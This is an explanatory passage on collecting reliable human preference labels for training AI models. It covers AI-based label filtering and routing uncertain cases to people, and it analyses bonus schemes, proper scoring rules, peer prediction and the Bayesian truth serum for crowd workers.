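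The team had not intended to remove those topics. It added back about 20,000 pairs, mostly mathematics and code, and relaxed the standard for prompts when choosing some of the others. One assistant's average score rose to 56.0, from 54.0 with TuluDPO and 54.2 with the first version. The new dataset also mixed sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, but it is a good reason to count the examples of each task before and after filtering.

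### When a small model's labels beat human ones

A developer can also use a model's labels instead of people's. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, small models were trained on 30% of the human labels in a dataset and then labelled the other 70%. On Anthropic's data, larger models did better when trained on the most confident 30% of the small models' labels than when trained on human labels for the whole 70%.

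One of the small models, with only 125 million parameters, matched the human labels 64% of the time. It could still be more accurate than the workers, because a mismatch can be the worker's mistake, and a model that learns from thousands of noisy labels averages out much of the noise. If the mistakes are independent, a 64% match implies that the model is right 85% of the time when the human labels are 70% accurate, and 73% of the time when they are 80% accurate. The model would be more accurate than the workers if their accuracy is below about 76%, which is plausible for this data but can't be determined from the match rate alone.

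Choosing a confidence threshold was difficult because the best one varied between datasets. The researchers got better results by keeping every label and weighting it by 2p − 1, where p is the probability the small model gave to its own choice. Across six combinations of model and dataset, weighting averaged 72.3%, compared with 68.5% for keeping only the most confident 30% of labels. A single combination accounts for more than half of that difference.

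The percentages are the share of prompts on which a separate reward model, rather than a person, scored the trained model's answer above one from its starting version. Training on a small reward model's labels may produce answers that a large reward model scores highly for reasons people don't care about. The starting versions also differed, because the researchers had trained each one on answers preferred by either the small model or the workers. They ran each experiment only once. A model's confident labels are probably useful, but the claim that they are better than human labels needs a test with human judges.

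### Giving people better information

The reward model that graded the results on Anthropic's data came from a project at the Chinese company Skywork AI that took a very different view of human labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and used people and AI models together to select 26 million of them.

The process began with about a million pairs and ran in eight rounds:

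1. People check a small set of pairs carefully, and AI models label a larger set.
2. A reward model trains on the AI-labelled set, and the team tests it on the human-checked one.
3. For each human-checked pair that the reward model gets wrong, the team finds eight similar unchecked pairs. For a pair it gets right, the number depends on its confidence, from four at 60% to one at 90%.
4. Several AI models label these new pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their instructions, and the team combines their answers.

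This concentrates the labelling on the kinds of question where the reward model disagrees with people. For the remaining tens of millions of pairs, the team used only AI models. It kept a label if the latest reward model agreed with it and sent the rest to the AI judges. It also tested agreement with a second reward model trained only on human-checked pairs.

In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs didn't improve on the initial reward model, while training on about 290,000 filtered pairs produced a model that beat the best earlier open reward model, which was nearly nine times larger. The team also reversed the labels on pairs from the 14 million it had rejected and added them to the training data, which raised the reward model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

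The team repeated the first round with different parts removed to see which ones mattered. Filtering by AI models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Showing those models similar human-checked examples added 0.9 points. Human checking helped most, but the size of the gain depended on the information the workers had.

| What workers could use | Average score | Gain |
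|---|---|---|
| No human checking | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes and guidelines for each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines and AI models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The notes described the type of task, how objective and controversial the question was, and what a good answer should contain. Workers with the full set of tools had to look up factual claims and have an AI model run any code. They could consult AI models but had to make the decision themselves.

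The same people labelled a different set of pairs in each condition. Reward models trained on the three sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 may only reflect differences between the sets, and the notes' advantage over no notes is barely larger than that. The gain from search and AI tools is much clearer. A browser would have helped the workers who preferred answers with dead links, because they couldn't have detected the dead links by reading more carefully.

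### Filtering labels from ordinary users

Users of an assistant are in one respect the best judges of its answers, because they know what they were asking for. But their judgments are hard to check. The developer can't insert golden questions, since users write their own prompts, and few users would put up with judging the same pair twice.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way round this for the screens on which an assistant such as ChatGPT shows two answers and asks which is better. Normally both answers come from the same model. Cai and Li would take one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, without telling the user which is which. People who read the answers will choose the stronger model's more often, and people who click at random will choose it half the time. If attentive users choose it with probability μ, then a user with commitment level η chooses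 it with probability

P(stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

If a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 74% of the time (μ), a user with η = 0.2 chooses it 55% of the time. Over 50 comparisons, the first user is expected to choose it 37 times and the second 27 times. A cut-off of 33 would misclassify roughly 7% of each group.

The method needs a good estimate of μ, the rate at which a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model. If a user picks the stronger model 60% of the time, they could be paying full attention to two models of similar quality (μ = 60%, η = 1) or very little attention to two models that differ obviously (μ = 100%, η = 0.2). Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few tens of comparisons to measure μ, but with 50 labels the estimate could be off by about 12 percentage points. An algorithm then estimates how attentiveness varies across users and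 how attentive each user is likely to be.

The researchers tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each, dropping the 20% who seemed least attentive. Training on the remaining labels raised an assistant's win rate over its original version by one to six percentage points, for example from 63% to 67%. The next table shows results for different pairs of models that wrote the answers. The last column shows the result if the developer knew exactly how attentive each user was.

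| Stronger model's win rate, μ | No filter | Inferred attentiveness | True attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

As the formula predicts, the filter does nothing when the two models are equally good. A very weak second model makes careless users easy to spot, but its answers are less useful for training and make the product worse for users.

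The bigger uncertainty is how real users would behave. The simulated users were a reward model with random clicks mixed in at the rate the method assumes. They all had the same taste, and their attention never depended on the length of the answers. A real user who likes short answers, or who mostly asks about things the weaker model does well, would look careless while giving good labels. Someone who always picks the longer answer would look attentive if the stronger model tends to write more. Cai and Li suggest grouping users with similar prompts, which would address differences in subject but not in taste.

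Public leaderboards such as Arena already have the kind of data this method uses, because they show visitors answers from two different models. But a leaderboard collects votes to find out which model is better, so it can't assume the answer when deciding whose votes to count. It could compare each visitor with the crowd, or check visitors' votes only on pairs of models whose order is beyond dispute. Comparing visitors with the crowd would make the ranking look more settled than it is, because the filter would tend to remove people who favour less popular models.

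### Sending only uncertain cases to people

These filters all use a model to decide which labels to keep after someone has paid for them. A developer can instead run the model first and ask people only about the cases where its confidence is low. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, tested this approach on judgments of factual accuracy instead of preferences. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models was accurate, and carefully selected raters had supplied the reference labels.

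The AI model broke each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict, repeating this process 50 times per sentence. Its rating was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that reached that verdict. In the first baseline, 475 workers from Prolific rated the sentences without help, with about five or six workers per sentence.

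The researchers kept the AI rating when its confidence was above 62% and used the workers' majority vote otherwise. This rule sent 280 sentences, 15% of the total, to the workers. On those, the AI model was right 60.5% of the time and the workers 71.3%. On the rest, the AI model was right about 92% of the time.

| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual workers | 75.1% |
| Majority of workers | 80.6% |
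| AI model | 87.7% |
| AI model, with workers on uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with workers shown evidence | 91.3% |

Routing therefore beat the AI model by 1.6 points, or about 30 sentences, even though the workers were much less accurate overall. It would also need only about 1,500 human ratings instead of 10,500. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which inflates it slightly. But routing beat the AI model alone at a range of thresholds, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

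The researchers then tried to help workers with the uncertain sentences. Nine groups saw different parts of the AI model's output, and a tenth saw none of it. The only version that significantly improved accuracy showed search results and selected quotations, without the model's reasoning or verdict. When the model's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised workers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, workers' accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

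Also showing workers the model's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to 86% when the model was right, but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong. The model was wrong on 40% of these sentences, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Another group saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. This neither misled nor helped them, perhaps because they had twice as much to read as in any other version.

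To get the final figure of 91.3%, the team collected more ratings from workers who saw the evidence and took majority votes, which reached 84.5% on the 280 uncertain sentences. But workers from the earlier experiments could take part again, so some had already practised, and practice made a large difference. In a later wave, individual workers without help reached 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Routing still beat either people or the AI model alone, at 90.3%, but the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing workers the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than giving them no help.

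Some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may therefore be due to practice, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who adopts routing will need to remeasure the 62% threshold and the benefit of the evidence as workers learn and models change, because both results come from one model and one group of people at one time.

Preference labels are harder to route. An AI model can be confident that most people would like an answer and still be wrong about a particular user, and searching for information won't settle the question. Jain and colleagues describe preferences as an area where humans are more accurate by definition.

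### Whether a model can filter out its own corrections

The main objection to these methods is that, like RE-PO, they are circular. A label that corrects a model's mistake contradicts the model, so a filter that treats contradictions as errors may remove the labels the developer needs most.

Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs, one answer is better but the other has an impressive link that doesn't work. If 300 workers click the link and choose the better answer, while 700 don't click and choose the other one, a reward model trained on these labels will score the answer with the dead link about 0.85 higher. If the developer then drops every label that contradicts the model, the 300 correct labels disappear and the 700 mistakes remain, so the next reward model is trained on labels that unanimously favour dead links. Flipping the contradicted labels is even worse, since it turns the 300 correct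 labels into 300 more mistakes.

A filter that uses only the size of the gap is safer. With a threshold of 80%, it drops all 1,000 pairs, because the model gives the answer with the link only a 70% chance. The developer learns nothing about links from this data but doesn't make the error worse. If the gap were large enough to pass, the filter would keep both the correct and the wrong labels. Such a filter can remove difficult subjects, as it may have done for Lin and colleagues, but it doesn't selectively remove labels from people who disagree with the model.

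The experiments are weaker evidence on this than their results suggest. Gao and colleagues couldn't have detected the problem, because their filter used the same reward model that defined the ground truth. The study of small models' labels used other reward models as judges, which may share the small models' mistakes. Lin and colleagues used GPT-4 as an outside judge, and it preferred the filtered results, but their reward models became no better at predicting people's choices.

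There is also evidence that many contradicted labels really are wrong. Wang and colleagues got a worse-than-chance result with the most suspect fifth of Anthropic's labels, and flipping labels improved the Skywork team's scores on several benchmarks, including one that checks answers for correctness. AI filtering can therefore help despite its circularity, at least when the filter has learned from carefully checked human labels. But in the Skywork project, AI filtering without human guidance achieved almost nothing, and people with search tools made the biggest difference.

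Routing has a milder form of the same weakness. It sends people the cases where the model is unsure, so nobody looks at the model's confident mistakes. In the DeepMind study, the 89.3% result still left about 205 sentences with the wrong rating. The AI model had confidently rated roughly 125 of them, so better workers or better evidence couldn't have fixed those.

A developer can limit the damage from a model's mistakes by also sending people a random sample of the cases the model labels with confidence, and by keeping a test set that no model has filtered. Accuracy measured on filtered pairs will rise whether or not the filter works, because the filter has removed the pairs that are hard for the model. Training the filter on one half of the data and applying it to the other half stops it from memorising the labels it filters, but mistakes that most workers share will appear in both halves.

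The most direct way to check the filter is to have experts, with search tools and plenty of time, judge 100 of the pairs whose labels it would drop for contradicting the model. If the experts agree with the original workers on 60 or more, the filter is removing labels that are more accurate than the model's own.

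## Bonuses for workers whose labels pass checks

A bonus gives workers a reason to label more carefully, whereas filtering can only choose among labels they have already produced. The company mixes repeated pairs or golden questions into the work and pays more to people who do well on them. Workers can then decide how much care the bonus is worth, so a badly designed one can cost money without changing how carefully they work.

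### Care that the company cannot see

Economists call this a hidden-action problem. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes the standard version, in which effort is a burden to the worker and the employer sees only a result that depends partly on luck. Pay can therefore depend only on the result. With preference labels, the effort is the commitment level η and the result is the number of checks passed. As in the earlier formulas, a worker passes each check with probability (1 + cη)/2, where c measures how strongly the chance of passing depends on effort.

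Liu and colleagues write down what each side wants when a worker labels a fixed number of pairs:

worker's benefit = G(pay) − E(η)

company's benefit = V(η) − pay

G is how much the pay is worth to the worker. Each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, so the worker dislikes risk. E is the burden of effort on the worker, and each further step towards full care adds at least as much burden as the last. V is how much the labels are worth to the company. The worker accepts the job only if it is at least as good as turning it down.

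In the ideal case, the company can see the worker's level of care, η, so it asks for a particular level and pays the lowest fixed wage the worker would accept. The best level is the point where a little more care would cost as much as it is worth. In one of the team's simulations, this was η = 0.94, because any further care cost more than it added.

In the real case, the company announces a pay rule and the worker chooses η. A fixed wage no longer works because the worker would get it even without taking care. But pay that depends on checks also depends on luck. A 90% chance of $60 costs the company $54 on average, while a worker who dislikes risk might value it no more than a guaranteed $50. The company has to cover the difference and gets nothing in return. Liu and colleagues judge a pay rule by its loss, the amount by which the company's benefit falls short of the ideal case.

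### A worked bonus with 50 repeated pairs

Suppose a company repeats 50 pairs a week and pays a bonus to anyone whose two labels match on at least 46 of them. With δ = 0.1, a fully careful worker matches on 95% of repeats and gets the bonus 90% of the time. A worker with η = 0.8 matches on 86% and gets it 15% of the time.

The size of the bonus depends on how much of a burden care is to the worker. If full care for a week feels like giving up $50, compared with clicking at random, and the burden rises with the square of η, then care on 80% of pairs (η = 0.8) feels like giving up $32. For simplicity, this calculation ignores the worker's dislike of risk for now. Going from η = 0.8 to full care adds $18 to the burden and raises the chance of the bonus by 74 percentage points, so a bonus of $24 seems to be enough.

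A $24 bonus isn't enough to make full care the worker's better choice, because the worker can also click at random. Full care earns about $22 of that bonus on average for $50 of effort, while random clicking earns almost nothing but takes no effort. Full care becomes the better choice only when the bonus is at least $56. If the company reliably drops anyone whose care falls below 80%, about $34 is enough, because workers also risk losing the job.

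The right cut-off also depends on δ. If the pairs are harder and δ is 0.2, a fully careful worker matches on 90% of repeats and gets the bonus only 43% of the time. Even a $60 bonus is then worth $26 on average, and the worker is better off clicking at random. The company needs to know how often careful people change their minds before it sets the cut-off.

A very demanding cut-off can be the cheapest in theory, but few people would accept such a rare bonus as regular pay. Dütting and colleagues explain that if a worker has only two possible levels of effort and doesn't mind risk, the cheapest rule pays only for the result that points most strongly to the higher level. If the levels are η = 0.8 and η = 1, that result is a perfect score, which is about 145 times as likely at η = 1 as at η = 0.8. Even a fully careful worker gets 50 out of 50 only 8% of the time, so the bonus would have to be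 about $236, and the worker would receive it roughly once every 13 weeks.

### Why workers settle just above the cut-off

A lower cut-off protects careful workers from bad luck, but it also lets them take less care. Suppose the company pays $60 for at least 43 matches out of 50. That is 86%, the average match rate of a worker with η = 0.8. A worker has a 99.7% chance of getting the bonus with full care and a 94% chance at η = 0.92. Easing off to 0.92 reduces the expected bonus by about $4 but saves about $8 worth of effort, so the worker is better off. Going much lower isn't worthwhile, because the risk of missing the bonus then rises too quickly.

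Liu and colleagues show that this happens in general. The reward for a little more care, plotted against the care a worker is already taking, is roughly a bell curve centred near the cut-off. Workers far above the cut-off are almost sure of the bonus, and workers far below it have almost no chance, so neither gains much from trying harder. A worker does best on the high-care side of the curve, at the point where the reward for a little more care is just worth the extra effort. More checks narrow the curve, so the worker can settle closer to the cut-off.

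The next table shows this for the same worker and $60 bonus, with the cut-off always at 86%. The last two columns give the standard deviation of pay under the fixed bonus, and under pay that rises steadily with each match and produces the same level of care.

| Repeats | Care the worker chooses (η) | Chance of missing the bonus | Swing in pay, fixed bonus | Swing in pay, steady rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
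| 50 | 0.92 | 6% | $14 | $8 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 3% | $10 | $4 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 1% | $7 | $2 |

If the worker stayed at η = 0.92 when the company went from 50 repeats to 200, the chance of missing the bonus would fall to 0.4%. Instead, the worker takes less care, and the chance is 3%. In earlier theory, the loss from a fixed bonus shrinks exponentially as checks are added, but that result assumes workers choose between a few separate levels of effort, when real workers can always take slightly less care.

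A company that wants a certain level of care should therefore set the cut-off below the match rate it expects. In this example, a worker facing a cut-off of 86% matches on 91% of repeats.

### Pay that rises with the pass rate

The alternative is to pay a small amount for every check passed. Each bit of extra care then raises expected pay by the same amount, wherever the worker starts. If the worker doesn't mind risk, Liu and colleagues give a simple formula for the rate:

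increase in pay from a 0% to a 100% pass rate = 2 × (cost of a little more care, per unit of η) / c

For the worker above to choose η = 0.92, this comes to $204, or $4.09 for each of the 50 repeats. If workers really didn't mind risk, a single repeat would work as well as 50, since only average pay would matter. With a single repeat, though, a worker's pay would change by $204 depending on whether two labels happened to match.

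Under steady pay, someone who clicks at random still matches on about 25 repeats and collects $102. The company could lower the base pay to compensate, but in practice it may not be able to, and Dütting and colleagues note that the standard model rules out negative payments. If the base pay can't fall, steady pay costs about $187 a week to get the same care as a $56 fixed bonus. Paying only for matches beyond the first 25 reduces the $187 to about $85.

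Steady pay also gives the company less control over how much care it gets, as Liu and colleagues point out in their paper on golden questions. A cut-off keeps workers near a known level of care, whereas under steady pay each worker stops when more effort is no longer worth it to them. Suppose full care costs a worker $60 instead of $50. Under steady pay, η drops from 0.92 to 0.77, but under the fixed bonus it only drops to 0.91. If full care costs $70, η is still 0.66 under steady pay, but under the fixed bonus no amount of care is worth the effort, so the worker clicks at random. A fixed bonus therefore suits a workforce of similar people, while steady pay is safer when the company knows little about its workers.

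### How quickly the losses shrink

For workers who dislike risk, Liu and colleagues prove how the company's loss depends on the number of checks n and the information in each check, I:

fixed bonus: loss of order 1/√(I n log n)

steady pay: loss of order 1/(I n)

They also prove that no other pay rule can shrink the loss faster than steady pay does. The loss comes from swings in pay and is roughly proportional to the square of their size. Under steady pay, luck averages out over the n checks, but a fixed bonus remains all or nothing, and workers keep choosing a level of care that leaves some chance of missing the bonus.

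Quadrupling the number of checks cuts the loss from steady pay to a quarter, but the loss from a fixed bonus only to slightly less than half. For example, going from 50 repeats to 200 leaves 43% of the fixed-bonus loss, and cutting it to a quarter would take about 500 repeats.

The formulas describe how the losses shrink but don't give their size, and with good checks both losses can be tiny. In the simulation with an ideal η of 0.94, the loss from steady pay was about 0.0123/n, compared with an ideal benefit to the company of 0.30. With 50 repeats, that loss is less than 0.1% of the benefit. A similar calculation for a fixed bonus gives about 0.3%. This small difference is a weak reason to choose one rule over the other, and a fixed bonus is easier to explain to workers. But the simulation set δ at only 0.02, and real workers may be much less consistent.

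### Better checks or bigger bonuses

The information in each check depends on c and on the worker's level of care:

I = c² / (1 − c²η²)

At η = 0.8, the information I is about 1.7 for repeated items with c = 0.9 and 0.026 for expert audits of close comparisons, where c is 0.16. Since I and n appear in the loss only as a product, it takes about 65 of these audits to match one repeat, and about 3,200 to match 50. When c is small, doubling it roughly quadruples I.

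A bigger bonus can't make up for a poor check, because raising the reward for care also raises the penalty for bad luck. To get η = 0.92 from the worker in the example with 50 of these audits, the steady rate would have to be $23 per match instead of $4.09. The worker's pay would then typically swing by $80 a week for the same amount of care, compared with $8 under repeats. If the simulation had used these audits instead of repeats, the company would have lost roughly a fifth of its ideal benefit.

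Bonuses involve a trade-off between incentives and risk, a subject for which the economist Bengt Holmström shared a Nobel prize. The prize committee said, in a statement quoted by PBS, that pay should lean towards a fixed salary where risk is high and towards performance where conditions are stable. A company that can only run weak checks should therefore rely mostly on base pay and careful hiring, and spend any extra money on better checks before it raises the bonus.

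Repeats may be less informative than these figures suggest. If δ is about 0.64, as the three-day test implied, c is 0.36 and I is only 0.14, which is five times the value for audits but a twelfth of the value for repeats with δ = 0.1. Golden questions with c = 0.96 have the highest I, about 2.2, provided that workers can't recognise them.

### When an AI model can earn the bonus

The model assumes that a worker who makes no effort has to guess. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies workers who can copy an AI's answer instead. Effort then matters only when the AI is wrong, so a worker gains less from checking the AI as it improves.

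Suppose reading a task properly costs the worker 5 cents of effort and always catches the AI's mistakes. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, reading raises the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points, so the company must pay 50 cents per correct answer to make reading worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the company must pay $5. Yin and colleagues prove that every rule based only on correctness has this problem, including bonuses for golden questions and for agreement with other workers. The required payment may grow more slowly under some rules, but it always grows without limit as AI errors become rarer.

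One proposal is for the company to plant wrong AI suggestions in a small share of tasks and pay a bonus to workers who correct them. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error, a bonus of slightly more than $1 gives workers enough reason to read every task, however accurate the AI normally is. The bonuses cost about 5 cents per task on average. The planted errors have to look like the AI's real ones, or workers will learn to spot them.

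A company can plant errors in the output of an AI it supplies, but not in that of a chatbot that a worker consults secretly. Yin and colleagues suggest using tasks that the AI is known to get wrong, though this changes the mix of tasks. For preference labels, these could be pairs on which careful people have overruled an AI model. Golden questions chosen with a reward model are a poor substitute, since a worker who copies a chatbot's answers will usually earn the bonus on them.

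### What the model leaves out

Liu and colleagues assume that a worker chooses one level of care and applies it to every pair, but real workers can change how careful they are as they go. A worker who can see their running score and has already missed five repeats under the 46-match rule knows they can no longer earn the bonus, so they have no reason to try for the rest of the week. Steady pay avoids this problem because every repeat is worth the same whatever happened before. A company that pays a fixed bonus can avoid it by hiding the score until the end of the week.

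The model also covers a single period in which nobody learns anything. Real workers become faster and more skilled over several months, so careful work takes them less effort, and the company finds out who is reliable. The prospect of more work may then matter more to a worker than any single bonus. The company in the model knows enough about how hard a worker finds the task and how they feel about risk to predict how they will respond to each pay rule. A real company would have to estimate these things from results, probably by trying different bonuses on similar groups.

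Workers in the model also cannot game the checks, so they can pass more of them only by taking more care. In practice, a bonus for matching labels also rewards a worker who always picks the longer answer. Dütting and colleagues describe a well-known argument for paying workers a fixed share of the value they produce. When an employer knows only some of the things a worker might do, this gives the best guaranteed result under a broad range of assumptions. The argument does not extend to bonuses based on match rate, because a match rate is only a sign of value, and a worker who always picks the longer answer raises it without producing more value.

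Finally, the model leaves out disputes. It treats the pay rule as binding, but only the company sees the results of the checks, and it saves money whenever it decides that a worker has failed. Liu and colleagues quote a Reddit post about workers who lost their jobs and then complained that they hadn't been paid. The poster blamed cheating, and some of those workers may well have cheated, but checks this noisy also fail honest people. Under the 46-match rule, a fully careful worker misses the $60 bonus about five times in a 50-week year, losing about $300. The company could let workers check the results by showing them the pairs on which their labels differed, but this would also teach them which kinds of pairs it repeats.

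## Paying for honest reports of confidence and for answers no one can check

Bonuses for passing checks reward workers for being right but give them no reason to admit doubt. A worker who thinks response A is probably better will choose A, and loses nothing by claiming to be certain. Economists and computer scientists have designed payment rules that reward workers for reporting their doubt honestly. Some work even when no correct answer is known, as with most preference labels.

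### Paying for an honest percentage

Suppose a worker is 70% sure that A is the better answer, and the pair is a golden question, so the company knows which answer is right. The company could pay one cent for each percentage point the worker gave to the right answer. If the worker says 70%, they earn 70 cents when A is right and 30 cents when B is, or 58 cents on average. But if they say 100%, they earn a dollar when A is right and nothing when B is, or 70 cents on average, so this rule encourages workers to exaggerate their confidence.

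Under a proper scoring rule, the honest percentage always has the highest average payoff. The best-known one uses squares. Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, tested a version in which the stated percentage changes the worker's chance of winning a fixed prize. If the worker gives A a probability of r, then

chance of the prize if A is right = 1 − (1 − r)²

chance of the prize if B is right = 1 − r²

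The last column of the table shows the overall chance for a worker who is really 70% sure of A.

| Stated confidence in A | If A is right | If B is right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 78% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 79% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 78% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 75% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Because errors are squared, a worker who raises their reported confidence in A from 90% to 100% adds one percentage point to their chance of winning if A is right, but loses 19 if B is. The overall chance of winning is 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)², where p is the worker's true confidence in A and r is the confidence they report. Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero only when r equals p, so honest reporting gives the best chance of winning.

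The rule also rewards careful reading. A worker who studies the answers and becomes 90% sure instead of 70% raises their chance of the prize from 79% to 91%. But small exaggerations cost workers almost nothing. A worker who is 70% sure but reports 80% lowers their chance by one percentage point, which is worth 0.4 cents with the 40-cent prize that Burdea and Woon offered.

### Letting workers skip

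A company may just want workers to skip the pairs they are unsure of. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) gives a payment rule for this. In its example, the reward starts at 10 cents and there are three hidden golden questions. Each correct answer to a golden question doubles the reward, each skip leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero, so a worker can earn at most 80 cents.

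In general, a correct answer to a golden question multiplies the reward by 1/T, where T is the minimum confidence the company wants workers to have before they answer. Answering with confidence p multiplies a worker's expected reward by p/T, while skipping leaves it unchanged. Answering therefore raises the expected reward only if p is above T.

With doubling, T is 50%, which does nothing for preference labels because a worker choosing between two answers is always at least 50% sure of the one they favour. To make workers skip below 80%, the company would multiply the reward by 1.25 for each correct answer. Answering would then multiply a worker's expected reward by 0.875 if they are 70% sure, so they should skip. At 90% the factor is 1.125, so they should answer. With three golden questions and the same 80-cent maximum, the reward would start at 41 cents.

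Shah and Zhou prove that losing everything after one mistake follows from a much weaker demand, that a worker whose attempted golden answers are all wrong gets nothing. Suppose a worker gets one golden question wrong and skips another, which earns zero under that demand. If the worker's confidence on the second question is exactly T, answering and skipping must pay the same on average, so answering must also pay zero on average. Since rewards can't be negative, the worker must get nothing even if the second answer is right.

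This harsh rule keeps pay for random clicking low. Someone who guesses on all three questions earns 10 cents on average. If the company paid for each question separately, with the same 80-cent maximum, the guesser would average 40 cents. But the rule is hard on good workers when there are many golden questions. Someone who gets 98% of them right has only a 36% chance of answering 50 without a mistake, and a single mistake loses the whole reward.

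Shah and Zhou report that data quality consistently improved in trials on Mechanical Turk with more than 900 worker-task pairs, often by a factor of two or more, at the same or lower cost. The questions had definite answers, such as whether a photograph shows the Golden Gate Bridge. With preference labels, workers would skip the pairs they were unsure about, so the data would lose the same close pairs that a confidence filter removes.

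If the company chooses clear pairs as golden questions, a worker who feels unsure about a pair can guess that it doesn't count, so neither rule gives them a reason to report their uncertainty honestly.

### Paying workers for agreeing

Without a known answer, a company can compare workers with each other. Suppose a user asks for help declining a friend's wedding invitation. Answer A is a long, warm letter and answer B is two polite lines. Workers know from experience that such pairs come in two equally common kinds. On one kind 85% of people prefer the long letter, and on the other only 45% do, so 65% prefer it overall. (The numbers are from Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, who used them for reviews of good and bad products.)

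The simplest rule, output agreement, pays a worker whenever their label matches another worker's. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of pair, with 85% of workers choosing A on the first kind and 45% on the second. A worker who prefers B should raise their estimate that the pair is of the second kind from 50% to 79%. They should then expect another worker to choose A with a probability of 0.79 × 45% + 0.21 × 85%, or about 54%. An honest B would match 46% of the time and a false A 54% of the time, so the worker expects to earn more by lying.

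Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 payment rules for unverifiable answers. Lehmann calls output agreement, which pays workers when their answers match, a disguised guessing game, because workers do best by guessing what most people will say. The rule comes from a 2004 computer game in which two players described the same picture and scored when their words matched. A player who recognised an Iberian lynx would do better to type "lynx", because the other player was more likely to type that too.

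### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues removed the reason to lie by treating each label as a forecast of someone else's label:

1. The worker chooses A or B.
2. The company calculates what that choice implies about other people. Someone who prefers A should expect another worker to choose A 71% of the time, and someone who prefers B should expect 54%.
3. The company scores this forecast against another worker's label with a proper scoring rule.

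With the quadratic rule, the worker's chance of the prize is as follows.

| Worker's label | Other worker chose A | Other worker chose B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 49% |
| B | 78% | 71% |

The worker who prefers B now has a 75% chance of the prize with an honest label and 72% with a false one. For a worker who prefers A, the chances are 79% and 76%. Neither has to calculate anything, because the company works out the forecast from the preference they report.

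The company does have to know how people's preferences are related, including the 85% and 45% in this example. It could estimate these relationships from past labels, but every new kind of prompt would need new estimates, and workers' own beliefs would have to be similar to those estimates.

### The Bayesian truth serum

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT published in 2004, gets the missing information from the workers. Each worker chooses an answer and also predicts what percentage of others will choose each one. The score for a label is then

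score = ln(actual share who chose the answer / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n predictions. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, describe the serum as rewarding answers that are "surprisingly common". It also scores the predictions, so workers have a reason to predict carefully.

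Suppose the wedding pair is of the second kind, so 45% of a large group choose the long letter (A) and 55% choose the short one (B). Workers who prefer A predict that 29% will choose B, and those who prefer B predict 46%. The average prediction for B is 37.5%, so B is more common than predicted and scores 0.38, while A is less common than predicted and scores −0.30.

Workers don't know the outcome in advance, but they can use their own preference to help predict it. Someone who prefers B expects B to be more popular than the average worker predicts. In this example, they can expect about 0.15 from an honest label and −0.19 from a false one, while someone who prefers A can expect 0.04 and −0.34, respectively.

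Honest workers can still lose, as everyone who chose A did here. Weaver and Prelec compare this to a student getting an exam question wrong without intending to. A low score on a few pairs is therefore poor evidence that a worker is careless. The original serum is also meant for large groups, but developers often collect one to five labels per pair. Lehmann notes that later versions work with two or three people.

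### When everyone gives the same empty answer

Honesty is guaranteed to pay best only if everyone else is honest. Suppose all workers choose the longer answer without reading. Under the peer prediction table above, each has a 92% chance of the prize, compared with an average of 78% when everyone is honest. Nobody gains by being the only one to read, since switching to B would lower that worker's chance to 78%. Economists call this situation, in which nobody does better by changing alone, a Nash equilibrium. Lehmann notes that the truth serum also has dishonest equilibria that pay at least as well as honesty.

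Gao, Mao and colleagues, in *Trick or Treat*, tested whether people find these equilibria. More than 3,000 Mechanical Turk workers played a game with a Halloween story. Each player secretly received one of two kinds of sweet, with odds that depended on the house they visited, and told a clown which kind it was. The clown paid each player based on their own claim and those of the other players. Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds and could see a summary of earlier claims.

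Under one payment rule, groups would earn an average of 0.91 per round by reporting honestly and 1.20 or 1.50 by always making the same claim. When identical claims paid more, most players settled on them. Another rule cut the payoff for identical claims to 0.15, compared with 0.50 for honesty. Players then stopped making identical claims but did not become honest. Most people who played alone, with no peer prediction, told the truth throughout.

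The game made collusion easy because players could watch each other's claims over many rounds. Telling the truth also took no effort, so payments had no effort to encourage. Workers judging preference pairs usually can't see each other's labels, but they can still coordinate if they all think of the same shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer.

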